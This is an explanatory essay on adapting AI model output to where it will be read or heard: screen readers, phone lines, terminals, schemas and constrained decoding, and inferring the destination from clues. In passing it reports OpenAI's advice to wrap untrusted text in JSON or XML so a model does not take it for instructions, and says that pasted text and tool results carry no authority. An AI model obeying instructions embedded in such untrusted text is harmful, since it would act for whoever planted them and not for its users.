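Some answers display correctly but are still useless to a blind reader. Participants in a study by Kodandaram and colleagues, who were aged 33 to 73 and used AI tools every day, described being told to "click the green button" or the button at the top right, even after they had said they were blind. One user asked for screen-reader-friendly instructions for sharing an Excel file, and ChatGPT still referred to a green button. Others got instructions such as "just click here", which might be clear enough on a web page with pictures.

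The difference is easy to see in a single step:

```text
Click the green button at the top right.

Press Tab until you hear "Share, button", then press Enter.
```

The second version gives the control's name, its type and the keys to press, and a sighted person can follow it too. One participant also wanted each step to include what the user should hear if it worked.

Most of the other problems raised in these interviews were also in the assistants' answers. Five people said that assistants wrote paragraphs when asked for separate steps. Six had received answers that seemed to mix in earlier conversations, such as instructions for VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, in reply to a question about JAWS on Windows. The cause may be the product's memory feature or the model, and users can't tell which. Seven were tired of describing their screen reader, browser and operating system in every new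 chat. These counts show how many people raised each problem, not how often it happens, and the interviews did not compare models.

A request for non-visual help sometimes works very well. Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust*, a personal blog post by one of the organization's auditors, describes a blind man who asked ChatGPT for instructions "from a blindness perspective". ChatGPT's advice on making an omelette relied on touch, sound and smell. Cooking may be easier to describe this way because the model doesn't need to know the layout of a particular program. Kodandaram and colleagues' participants had often uploaded screenshots, which may also have led the model to refer to colors and positions.

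Many people never ask for accessible answers. In an experiment reported in *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), only two of 12 blind screen reader users mentioned a screen reader or asked for non-visual alternatives when they used their ordinary tools. Whether an assistant should try to infer a disability in such cases is a separate question of evidence and privacy.

### An assistant that knows about the screen reader

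Chen and colleagues built AskEase, an assistant that runs inside the free screen reader NVDA. With each question, it sends the model a screenshot, the name and type of the control the user is on, and relevant passages from the software's documentation. If the user gets stuck, it adds a record of the keys they pressed and the speech they heard. AskEase always instructs the model to give keyboard commands and the exact names of controls, use short sentences, and avoid purely visual descriptions. The answer arrives as a numbered list that the user can step through with a shortcut, without leaving the program they need help with.

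In the experiment, each participant did four unfamiliar tasks in either Word or Excel, two with AskEase and two with their usual tools. They had 20 minutes for each pair, and the researchers varied the order. Eight participants usually used a chat assistant, three searched the web and one used a coding agent. Participants finished 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and 6 of 24 with their usual tools. On seven-point scales, they rated their effort about 1.4 points lower and their frustration about 1.6 points lower with AskEase.

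One participant, a programmer, did better by having his coding agent do both Excel tasks. This took under eight minutes, although the agent emptied the file at one point and he had to work from a copy. For some people, having the software do the job may be better than any set of instructions, provided they can check the result.

The experiment is good evidence that AskEase as a whole helps, but it can't show how much of the gain came from better wording, because AskEase changed both the interface and the answers. Its users switched windows less and didn't have to describe their screens, and the model had documentation that the other tools may have lacked. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could have people use the same AskEase window with and without the instructions about keyboards and visual descriptions.

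AskEase's first answers were also unreliable, even when the destination was known. In a separate test, two of the researchers, both beginners with NVDA, turned off their displays and attempted 45 tasks across 12 applications. They completed 18 after one answer and another 25 after up to three rounds of further help. In one of the two tasks they failed, they asked for help drawing a red circle in Paint, and AskEase suggested dragging the mouse.

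### Terminals and coding agents

Terminal output is hard to navigate with a screen reader, even though it is all text. It has no headings to jump between, and its tables are only characters lined up with spaces. One of Cha and colleagues' participants described reading a list of running processes. His screen reader could not indicate which number was the process ID and which was the running time, so he had to memorize the order of the columns and count along each row. He now pastes the output into ChatGPT and asks for the value he wants. If the assistant answered with another table aligned by spaces, he would have the same problem again.

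Many coding agents show an animated symbol while they work. The animation repeatedly rewrites part of the screen, and a screen reader may treat each change as new text to speak. In *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, Haque and Csallner (2026) collected complaints of this kind from the public channels of GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and OpenCode. They searched for accessibility terms, ran the 2,652 results through three AI models, and kept the 600 that all three classified as relevant. In a hand check of 50 of those, 47 were clearly about visual accessibility.

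Users described confusing speech, skipped lines and redraws that made them lose their place. A VoiceOver user could not tell when Codex had finished an answer, and regularly copied the terminal's contents into a text editor to listen for differences. These are interface faults, and several command-line tools now offer screen reader modes that can prevent some of them.

People with low vision often don't use a screen reader, and they reported different problems. Haque and Csallner's largest group was 262 reports about screen readers and other assistive technology, but another 215 were about color and contrast and 90 were about text size and layout. In one report, parts of the code in Claude Code were nearly the same color as the background, and the user could read them only by selecting them. A color-blind developer struggled to tell added lines from removed ones. Users who enlarged the text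 found that fixed headers then took up much of the window. One OpenCode user reported that every level of heading looked like body text. This is the opposite of using a bold line as a heading, because a screen reader can detect the headings but users can't pick them out by sight.

A model can do little about contrast, but it can avoid relying on color to identify things, as in "the lines in red". It can also keep tables narrow, because someone who magnifies the screen sees only a small part of it at a time and may have to scroll away from a row's name to read its last value.

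Complaint counts are a poor guide to how common each problem is. Screen reader and assistive technology issues made up 92% of the classified Copilot reports, but five people filed 44% of all the Copilot reports in the collection.

### What the faults cost

The AskEase experiment is the only one of these studies to measure a loss in completed work, but it compared whole tools rather than formatting alone. None of these studies timed blind users on the same answer with and without real headings, so how much time bad formatting adds is unknown. Kodandaram and colleagues cite older research on web search in which blind users took an average of 106 seconds to get through results that took sighted users about 36. A long answer without headings probably has a similar effect, but this is an inference.

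Evidence of lost content comes only from users' reports. Users have reported that screen readers skip lines in terminals, and the blind man in the Digital Accessibility Centre's post said his software could not fully read Copilot's answers. Complaints probably understate this harm, because a person who never hears a line has no reason to report it.

The mistakes that users cannot spot are more serious. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that a blind person often cannot confirm an AI description of visual material without sighted help. In their interviews, for example, Adnin and Das gave participants a photograph of a man with a dog. The app Be My AI described him as holding his white cane in his left hand and the leash in his right, when it was the other way round, and called the dog a Rottweiler. Three participants doubted the breed because they knew which dogs usually work as guides,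 but no background knowledge would tell them which hand held the cane.

Errors in text are easier to check in principle, but checking by ear takes longer. If an answer names a menu that doesn't exist, a sighted user sees at a glance that it is missing. Kodandaram and colleagues' participants had to search the program with a screen reader before they could be sure the mistake wasn't theirs. One of Cha and colleagues' participants described blind people as "the group that's probably least able to tell" when a model is making things up. Many still found the tools well worth using. Another of Cha and colleagues' participants had ChatGPT find a missing parenthesis on line 998 of a program, a search that could otherwise take a day.

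Blind and low-vision users also report being excluded from work tools. One of Cha and colleagues' participants watched sighted developers produce large amounts of code with Cursor, which was not yet accessible to him, and wondered what he was missing. An NVDA user in Haque and Csallner's collection preferred Cursor's AI but had to use Copilot for accessibility reasons. Neither account shows how many people are in the same position.

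Maintainers commented on 66.4% of the Copilot reports, compared with 4.2% for Claude Code and 2.8% for Codex. Automated accounts closed nearly three-quarters of the Claude Code reports. These closures make it harder for users to know whether a person has read their complaint, though they don't show whether anyone fixed the problems.

### Which standards and laws reach an answer

The main technical standard is the *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines* (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium. It covers web page content and makes no exception for text that a model wrote. Structure that people can see must also be present in the page's code, so bold text that serves as a heading can fail the standard if the code doesn't mark it as one. Status messages, such as a notice that an answer is ready, must reach a screen reader without the user having to look for them.

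WCAG also has a rule against instructions that rely only on shape, color or position. It applies to instructions for using the page's own content, so it would cover an instruction to press a green button on the chat page itself. It less clearly covers an answer about a green button in Excel. When the answer is itself a web page, the whole standard is relevant. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) reviews a test of three AI website builders, none of which met WCAG 2.1 at level AA, the level that laws and contracts usually require.

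WCAG is binding only where a law or contract adopts it. In 2024 the US Department of Justice adopted a rule making WCAG 2.1 the standard for state and local governments' websites and apps. The Americans with Disabilities Act also requires employers to provide reasonable accommodations, as Cha and colleagues note, so the duty falls on the company that chooses an inaccessible coding tool, not on the tool's maker. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to listed products and services, including online shopping and consumer banking. General-purpose chat assistants are not listed, but a bank that builds one into its customer service probably has to make it accessible.

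## Telling the assistant where its output goes

AskEase ran inside a screen reader, so its makers knew how people would receive the answers and could ask the model for keyboard commands. Most developers know as much about their own products. For example, a company that connects a model to a telephone line knows that callers will hear the replies, and can tell the model this in one sentence.

### A sentence in the system prompt

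The system prompt is a good place to describe the destination when it is the same for everyone who uses a product. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra tends to write lists, tables and Markdown to make its answers easy to scan, and advises developers who want prose to ask for it. It also describes Astra as better than earlier models at following instructions, but more sensitive to unclear or conflicting ones.

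Suppose a water company puts an assistant on its phone line. A developer who has just heard a test call full of "asterisk asterisk" might write this:

```text
You are a helpful assistant for Northgate Water customers.
Never use asterisks, hash signs or bullet points.
```

The model can follow this prompt exactly and still fail the caller by numbering the steps "1)" and "2)", putting repair times in a table, giving a long web address or writing "see the list below". The prompt bans three symbols without giving a reason, and a developer who just disliked how asterisks look in an email could have written the same prompt.

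A better prompt states the destination and what follows from it:

```text
You answer Northgate Water's customer phone line. A text-to-speech
program reads your replies aloud. Callers hear each reply once and
can't see the text. Some will be dealing with an emergency, such as
a burst pipe.
```

So talk the way a good call handler does. Start with the answer, or
with the most urgent step, and stop after two or three short
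sentences so the caller can respond. Give long procedures one step
at a time. Write prices, dates and times the way people say them.
If a caller needs a web address, offer to text it with send_sms.
```

This prompt contains nothing about tables, but a capable model can infer that they are useless to someone who hears each reply once. The prompt also gives the model a way to pass on a web address.

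In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher gives similar advice about coding agents. Newer models handle nuance better, so very specific instructions that once helped can now make results worse. Provencher also says that guidance written for a smaller model may constrain Astra too much. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a measured result. Small models may still need explicit rules, though they may also break them, as the coffee-shop assistant did with its prices.

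A declaration can go out of date. If the water company later adds a chat window to its website and reuses the prompt, people reading on a screen will get answers written for the telephone. It is safer for the software that handles the call to insert the prompt's first paragraph, so that the prompt includes it only for phone calls.

### Saved preferences and tool descriptions

Users can also declare a destination, since several assistants have a settings field for standing instructions. An unsigned article from Disability World describes this field as the workaround that screen reader users have settled on. The article suggests that developers name the screen reader in their instructions, rule out em dashes, and ask for short paragraphs, with real headings or numbered lists where structure helps. The same wording would also work in the settings field. Whether em dashes cause trouble depends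 on the user's speech settings, but asking for real headings makes sense in any window that renders them. A saved instruction also spares people from describing their setup in every new chat.

A saved preference applies to all of a user's requests, but the destination can change from one request to the next. A blind user who asks for a newsletter to send to 200 sighted customers doesn't want it written for a screen reader. The user can avoid this by starting the saved preference with "When I'm reading your answer myself".

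Tool descriptions can declare a destination for a single piece of text. The water company's might read:

```text
send_sms(text)
Sends a text message to the caller's phone. The phone shows plain
text, so Markdown appears as symbols. Write web addresses in full.
Keep it under 160 characters, or the network may split it.
```

The assistant now writes both a spoken reply and a text message during one phone call. A web address is useful only in the text message.

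### Screen reader modes in command-line tools

Some coding agents let users indicate through a setting that they use a screen reader. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with a screen reader* describes three ways to do this: a flag for one session, an environment variable for every session started from a shell, and a saved setting for the whole machine. Claude Code then prints plain lines in order, with labels such as "you:" and "claude:" that users can search for. It turns menus into numbered lists and tables in Claude's replies into sentences of the form "Header: value", and it rings the terminal bell when a reply is ready. Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader*, also recommends this mode for braille displays, slow connections and transcripts.

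Claude Code doesn't turn this mode on by itself when a screen reader is running. GitHub Copilot CLI does, at least in the experimental interface that GitHub (2026) announced in June. When that interface detects a screen reader, it labels its icons and stops its animations. Google's Gemini CLI has a screen reader flag and, if the user omits it, follows a saved accessibility setting. In screen reader mode, it replaces its loading animation with words such as "responding".

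Detection saves people from having to find the setting, but it would miss a screen reader running on another machine. Programmers often run Claude Code on a remote machine while the screen reader runs on their laptop, and Anthropic tells these users to set the variable on the remote machine themselves. The tools differ partly because, as GitHub notes, terminals have no comprehensive accessibility standard comparable to WCAG.

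Anthropic's documentation describes changes to the display but doesn't mention any message to the model. A model that hasn't been told about the screen reader may still refer to "the lines in red" or draw a diagram out of dashes, and the display mode won't correct either. Claude Code users can tell the model themselves by adding a sentence to their saved instructions.

### How structured output works

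When the destination is a program, the developer can enforce a format as well as request it. OpenAI's JSON mode, introduced in 2023, made valid JSON more likely but didn't guarantee the fields a program needed. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a stricter feature: the developer supplies a schema and the reply follows it. In OpenAI's test on complex schemas, a new version of GPT-4o followed the schema every time, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 did so less than 40% of the time. Developers can apply the schema to the reply or to the inputs the model sends to a tool. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same two options for Claude.

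Both companies use *constrained decoding*. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. In constrained decoding, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about what may come next. Before each pick, it removes every token that would break those rules and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

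For example, a schema might require a whole number after `"size_gb":`. If the model gives 45% to `2`, 15% to `1`, 25% to a quotation mark and 15% to the word "about", the software removes the last two because a whole number can't begin with either. The two digits total 60%, so dividing by 0.6 raises `2` to 75% and `1` to 25%. The program gets a number it can use, but the output won't show that the model might have written "about 2" unless the developer adds a field for uncertainty.

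The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders on why strict schemas aren't the default. The first request with a new schema is slow because OpenAI has to build the grammar, and some complicated schemas aren't supported. Failures with strict schemas are rarer but worse, since a model that makes a mistake can get stuck printing valid output in a loop.

A schema guarantees only the form of the reply. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested tool calls from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Without schema enforcement, all the calls were valid and about 55% named the right function with the right inputs. Enforcing the schema changed neither figure. A schema also doesn't identify where the reply will end up. The text in a field called "summary" may be stored in a database, sent in an email or played over a loudspeaker, so the field's description should specify which.

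### Does a schema make the answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring a strict output format often lowered models' scores. They gave five models reasoning problems and classification tasks, and compared free text with increasingly strict formats. On school arithmetic, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% when the prompt asked only for JSON and 49.3% when it also specified the fields. Llama 3 8B fell from 64.7% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%.

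JSON mode gave the worst results on most of the reasoning tests. In one test, which required joining the last letters of several names, all of GPT-3.5's JSON-mode replies put the answer field before the reasoning field. Because a model writes from left to right, GPT-3.5 had committed to an answer before doing any visible work. In classification, by contrast, JSON mode considerably improved Gemini's score on a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, perhaps because it kept the model to the permitted answers.

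The main reply came in November 2024 from .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt found that one of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With improved prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with a schema than without one on all three reasoning tests: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The largest gain, four points, was six questions out of 150. Kurt's results are good evidence that a schema needn't hurt performance, but gains this small are only weak evidence that it helps.

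Later researchers separated the effect of asking for JSON in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it by restricting which tokens the software allows. *The Format Tax* attributes most of the loss in performance to the request. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered performance by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered performance by another 1.6. Markdown was one of the four formats tested, so the loss isn't confined to data meant for programs. Three of the four closed models lost almost nothing when asked for a format.

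Verma reached the opposite conclusion from 200 school arithmetic problems, each run five times:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Verma's results and those in *The Format Tax* differ less than they seem to. Verma's large drop comes from one model out of three, and the average in *The Format Tax* includes some large drops too. On competition mathematics, enforcing JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by a further 6.5 points and SmolLM3-3B's by a further 10.9.

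Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose the model has finished reasoning, and the correct answer fits the schema. Let *P* be the probability that the model would write that answer unaided, and let *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on be the share of probability that the permitted tokens hold at each step along the way. With the filter on, the probability becomes

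*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × …)

No share can exceed 1, so the result is never lower than *P*. If `2` was the correct size in the earlier example, *Z* was 0.6 and the chance of a right answer rose from 45% to 75%. In tests on open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and format, which is consistent with the proof.

The proof counts a correct answer in an unreadable format as wrong, which is fair if a program has to read it. But the proof takes the reasoning as given. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a schema can help or hurt when the model has to reason inside it, and the largest losses occur in this case. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models hard competition problems with a long JSON template. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with the template, but only to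 80.7% with an equally detailed request for prose. Much of Haiku's loss came from reaching its length limit before it had finished. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points, and Fan found a loss of that size even after raising the limit enough to prevent cut-offs.

Yet Haiku 4.5 lost nothing on competition mathematics in *The Format Tax*. The schemas probably explain the difference. Fan's had fields for an account of the problem, the known values, an approach, checked steps and an answer, whereas the one in *The Format Tax* had fields only for reasoning and an answer. Fan also reports a drop from 96.2% to 91.0% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, but that is a difference of seven problems out of 133, too few to settle whether the best models are affected.

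The remedy, letting models reason before they format the answer, is less disputed. When Fan let models solve the problem in prose and then convert it to JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini 87%. In *The Format Tax*, a separate formatting step significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) gets a similar benefit in a single pass by applying the schema only after the model finishes reasoning. Applying it too early cut accuracy on school arithmetic by over 30%. Models that reason in hidden text before replying already work in roughly this order.

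A developer can therefore put the reasoning field first, keep the schema short and compare results with and without enforcement on the model they plan to use. Formats other than JSON need particular care. In *The Format Tax*, GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with enforced XML. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

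### What Unix and the web already do

Software had to deal with unknown output destinations long before language models existed. On Unix, `ls` makes one call to a function named `isatty` to check whether its output is going to a terminal. The check is reliable, but it can't detect whether a person will read the output. If someone sends a long list to a pager, a program that shows text one screen at a time, `isatty` reports no terminal even though a person is reading. Many programs therefore let the user override the check, for instance with `--color=always`.

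The check can't reveal a screen reader either, because the output still goes to a terminal. Google's command-line tool gdcloud has a separate setting for screen readers. According to Google Cloud's *Enable accessibility features*, the setting turns boxed tables into flat lists and animations into words and percentages. The progress messages go to a second output channel, standard error, which keeps them out of the data if another program is collecting it.

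On the web, the browser declares what it can use. With each request it sends a line like this one:

```text
Accept: text/html, application/json;q=0.5, */*;q=0.1
```

Here the browser requests a web page first, JSON second, and anything else as a last resort. The numbers are weights from 0 to 1, and an entry without one counts as 1. The server picks a version and labels it with a `Content-Type` line so the browser can process it correctly. According to the HTTP standard, a server can't determine what is best for a user from these preferences alone, because it has no information about whether the person wants to read the page on a screen or on paper.

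A comparable signal for assistants would need to cover that second kind of fact as well. For a smart speaker with a small display, it might look like this:

```text
destination: speech; also a 5-inch screen
markup: none in speech, Markdown on the screen
user can: interrupt, ask for a repeat
user can't: skim or copy the speech
length: about 20 seconds of speech
links: show on the screen
person present: yes
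```

Only the first two lines resemble what a browser sends. A web page can be any length because its reader can scroll, but an assistant answering through a speaker needs to know that its listener can't. OpenAI's 2024 draft of its Model Spec had an "interactive" setting that covered little more than the last line. Describing what users can do also protects their privacy, because the model can use "can move by heading" to structure an answer without anyone having to disclose that they are blind.

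The reply should carry a format label too, as web responses do. If a model returned its text marked "Markdown", the next program could use the label to render or convert the text before passing it on.

### Whose job is it?

A developer might object that Markdown is a well-defined notation, so the model should write it and the application should convert it into whatever the destination needs. Some faults do belong to the interface. xogium's *The text mode lie* contrasts older command-line programs, which print each line below the last, with newer ones such as Gemini CLI, which treat the window as a grid and place text anywhere on it. The older kind suits a screen reader, and the model can't make the newer kind behave like it by changing its wording. Outsiders can sometimes help, as with the browser extension described in *Screen Reader Mitigation Analysis on Gemini* (wiscer, 2026), which works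 around some but not all of the barriers in Google's web app.

The application is also the right place to deal with symbols, because a converter there can remove stray asterisks every time, whichever model wrote the answer, whereas a system prompt only makes them less likely. The converter has to parse the Markdown, though. A filter that strips every asterisk would change `"*.gz"` to `".gz"` in the command for clearing old logs, and the command would then find nothing to delete.

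A good converter can even rescue part of a table. In the style of Claude Code's screen reader mode, the table of log folders would come out like this:

```text
Folder: /var/log/nginx. Size: 4 GB. Safe to clear: yes.
Folder: /var/log/app. Size: 2 GB. Safe to clear: yes.
Folder: /var/log/audit. Size: 1 GB. Safe to clear: no.
```

A caller can now tell what the last "no" means, but a more useful answer would be "You can free six gigabytes by clearing the nginx and app logs. Leave the audit logs alone." To produce that, the converter would need the person's question, and it would have to add up two of the sizes and identify the exception as important enough for its own sentence.

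Length is similar. An application can cut a reply off after forty words, but it can't detect whether it removed a warning. It can also delete a table and leave in the "see below" that refers to it. A second model could rewrite the whole answer, but that would add a delay, and somebody would have to tell that model the destination instead.

| Problem | The application's part | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
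| Stray symbols | Render or convert the markup | Write valid markup, or none if told so |
| Tables | Attach each heading to its value | Choose which comparison matters and state it |
| Length | State the limit | Decide what to leave out |
| "See below", "the green button" | Report what the user can see and do | Refer to things by name |
| Data for a program | Enforce a schema | Put the right values in it |

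The system prompt has to match how the application converts the assistant's output. If a speech application turns headings into pauses, a prompt that bans headings removes the pauses. The prompt should therefore describe what reaches the user after this conversion, for example "headings become pauses, and bold text sounds like any other text."

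## Estimating the destination from clues in the request

When nobody has declared the destination, an assistant can still estimate it from *clues*, which are features of the request that make one destination more likely than another. A clue is strong if it appears much more often in requests with that destination than in other requests. A feature that is about equally common across all destinations doesn't help, even if it looks suggestive.

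OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lets an assistant change the format of an answer based on clues, without an explicit instruction. Contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can override the spec's lowest level of rules, called guidelines, which include the rule about writing differently for people and for programs.

### Seven clues and their innocent explanations

| Clue | What it suggests | Another explanation | Strength |
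|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt names a product | The place where that product delivers answers | The developer has reused the prompt somewhere else | Strong if the product has one destination, otherwise weak |
| The prompt itself contains Markdown | A screen that renders it | Developers use headings to organize instructions that users never see | Weak |
| "Output only the code" | A program or a file | Someone in a chat window is tired of explanations | Strong for leaving out comments, moderate for leaving out Markdown |
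| Tools for texting a caller or running shell commands | A phone line or a terminal | One list of tools serves several interfaces | Moderate |
| Pasted shell output | A terminal | The user copied it from a terminal into a chat window | Weak |
| Long, unpunctuated text that looks dictated | Speech | The user dictates but reads the replies, or types in a hurry | Moderate at best |
| A complaint about hearing asterisks | Speech | A developer is describing what customers hear | Very strong |

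These grades are rough judgments. A developer with access to a product's logs could replace them with counts.

A company's name is a less useful clue than a product's name. "You are the assistant for Northgate Water" could refer to a phone line, a website or an app, whereas "You answer Northgate Water's calls" is almost an explicit statement that the answers will be heard over the phone.

Markup in a prompt is often unrelated to where the reply will appear. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text, such as a customer's email, inside JSON, XML or YAML if no dedicated block is available, so that the model is less likely to mistake the text for instructions. A prompt full of JSON may therefore come from a careful developer whose users read ordinary replies in a chat window.

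The exact wording of a request for code matters. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for just an HTML form, "with no markdown formatting". The assistant should return bare code, which might go straight into a file. Without that phrase, OpenAI wants the reply to include some surrounding text and formatting. "Output only the code" falls between the two, because it rules out an explanation but may not rule out a code block.

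Tools can also show whether a person is present. Another of OpenAI's examples gives the assistant a tool for asking clarifying questions, which would be pointless if nobody could answer them. A tool for running shell commands is a weaker clue to where the answer will appear, since coding agents run in desktop apps and browsers as well as terminals.

Pasted shell output can suggest that the answer won't be read in a terminal, because the user had to copy the output from one window to another, and the second was probably a chat window. If a whole log file arrives without comment, however, a command may have sent it. OpenAI's rules treat quoted text and tool results as information with no authority, so "plain text only" in a pasted file may describe what that file's readers need rather than what the user needs.

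Even a complaint about asterisks leaves some uncertainty about the destination. "I keep hearing 'asterisk'" suggests speech, while "Why are there stars everywhere?" suggests a screen that shows raw Markdown. But a user who hears the answer may also have it on a screen, as with features like ChatGPT's Read Aloud.

The absence of a clue usually shows much less than its presence. Most of the blind participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment never mentioned a screen reader to their ordinary tools. If that is typical, the lack of a mention only slightly lowers the chance that the person asking uses one.

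### What a missing system prompt shows

Finished consumer products usually have a system prompt, so a request without one is more likely to come from a script, a developer trying out the model, or a small tool whose author put all the instructions in the user's message. Some of these setups display raw text, so Markdown is somewhat less likely to be rendered when the system prompt is missing.

A person may still be reading the answer when a request has no system prompt. The developer may be using a test page that renders Markdown. OpenAI tells its models to assume by default that they are talking to a person, and a missing system prompt alone doesn't override that.

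But this default covers only whether a person is present. A developer who runs a ten-line script and reads the reply in a terminal is present and can answer questions, but sees Markdown asterisks as literal characters. An assistant therefore needs to estimate separately whether a person is present and how the reply will be rendered.

### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the answers to 10% of the requests an assistant receives go somewhere that doesn't render Markdown. Text that looks dictated appears in 27% of those requests and 7% of the rest. The assistant then receives a long, unpunctuated message that looks dictated.

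Out of 1,000 requests, 100 go to places without rendering, and 27 of these look dictated. The other 900 go to places that render Markdown, and 63 of these look dictated. That makes 90 dictation-like messages, of which 27 go where nothing renders Markdown. The same calculation with probabilities is:

```text
             0.10 × 0.27               0.027
  ---------------------------------  = -----  = 30%
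  (0.10 × 0.27)  +  (0.90 × 0.07)      0.090
```

Dictation-like text in a request triples the estimated probability that the answer won't be rendered, from 10% to about 30%. Such text is almost four times as common when answers aren't rendered, but rendering is still more likely because nine times as many requests have answers that are rendered.

The starting figure matters as much as the clue. If only 1% of answers went unrendered, as might happen in a company's own chat app, the same message would raise the estimate to about 4%. If half went unrendered, the message would raise it to 79%. A developer may therefore learn more by measuring the starting figure for a product than by collecting extra clues.

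Normal punctuation in a message is weaker evidence. It lowers the estimated chance that the request is unrendered only from 10% to 8%, because 73% of the unrendered requests also have normal punctuation.

None of these percentages settles the format, because that also depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Two clues with the same cause

The odds form of Bayes' rule is shorter and makes it easy to add more clues. The odds of no rendering start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the strength of the clue, 27 to 7, gives 27 to 63, which is a probability of 30%, as before. If a second clue is independent of the first, the assistant can multiply by its strength as well.

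Suppose the same message contains "pseudo" where the user must have meant `sudo`, a Unix command that sounds similar. Speech recognition makes this kind of mistake. For simplicity, suppose also that a third of dictation-like messages contain such an error, wherever the answers go, and that no other messages do. The error then appears in 9% of the unrendered requests and 2.3% of the rest, so on its own it is exactly as strong as the first clue.

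Multiplying by both clues gives odds of 81 to 49, or 62%, but counting the messages still gives 30%. The error appears in 9 of the 27 dictation-like messages that go unrendered and 21 of the 63 that are rendered, so 9 of the 30 messages with the error go unrendered. The second clue is only further evidence that the user was dictating, which was already included in the estimate. In practice, the second clue might raise the estimate a little, because some text that looks dictated is careless typing, but not to anywhere near 62%.

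Many of the clues in the table can share a cause. Programmers are more likely than other people to paste shell output, put backticks around file names and ask for only the command, and one programmer may do all three in an ordinary chat window. A useful check is to assume the cause of the first clue and ask whether the second would still be surprising. An unpunctuated message and a tool for ending a phone call pass this check fairly well, because the user wrote the message and the developer provided the tool.

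Language models don't work through these sums before each reply. The error matters more to developers whose software picks a format by adding up points. Their software would make the same mistake if it added three points for three signs of dictation.

### Revising the estimate during a conversation

The assistant can check its estimate against the user's replies. If the user responds to a table with "Why does the third row say no?", they can probably see it. If they ask "What was the second one again?", they may be listening. A user who quotes `**Warning:**` with its asterisks may be looking at raw text, although the copy buttons in some chat windows copy the Markdown even when the answer is displayed properly.

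A single strong clue can reverse the estimate. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that complaints about hearing asterisks are 100 times as common where Markdown isn't rendered as where it is. After the dictated message, the odds that Markdown isn't rendered were 3 to 7. The complaint raises them to 300 to 7, a probability of about 98%.

An assistant that has stopped using tables after such a complaint shouldn't go back to them when the user asks about something else. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI's 2025 rules favor assuming that earlier context still matters, while considering signs such as the time between messages. That time is especially relevant to the destination, because someone who asked a question from the car at eight in the morning may reopen the conversation at a desk at ten.

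A correction can also disappear from the text available to the model. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may drop parts of a very long conversation, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information, and that the user may not know which parts remain available to the model. If the asterisks come back after two hours, the complaint may be among the dropped parts. A developer can avoid this by having the software save the correction and send it with each request.

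### Which corrections to keep

In the 2025 Model Spec, a frustrated user tells the assistant to stop presenting both sides of an issue. The assistant agrees to stop for the rest of that conversation and adds that the user can ask for the same in future ones. This rule is sensible for formatting too, but people who don't know they can ask have to repeat themselves.

OpenAI dealt with memory more fully in October 2026, when it added the section "Consider context carefully" on how a model should handle past conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. The same revision removed the headings "use Markdown" and, for voice, "be concise and conversational", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). OpenAI now deliberately leaves many details of style to users' preferences, so evidence about those preferences matters more.

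Under the new rules, models should carry forward preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them, 日本時事新聞 reports. But they shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user asks, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

For destinations, the reason behind a correction often shows which rule applies:

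```text
I'm driving, so don't give me lists.

My screen reader runs your table cells together.
```

The first correction stops applying when the drive ends. The second is about equipment the user will probably still have tomorrow, so it is worth keeping, at least until an update to the app or screen reader fixes the problem. If a user just writes "no tables please", the assistant should follow the request for the rest of the conversation but not assume it applies to the next one.

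Blind participants in a study by Kodandaram and colleagues complained that they had to describe their setup again in every chat, and that they got answers that seemed to mix in earlier ones.

"Consider context carefully" also asks models to distinguish what a user said from what they inferred. A memory could record the complaint about tables in either of these ways:

```text
The user is blind.

The user said that their screen reader runs table cells together.
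```

The second note is accurate and specifies what the model should change. The first is a guess that gives no guidance about tables, and the user may never find out about it.

Cornelißen reports that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If a user who has always seemed to dislike tables asks for one, the assistant should provide it.

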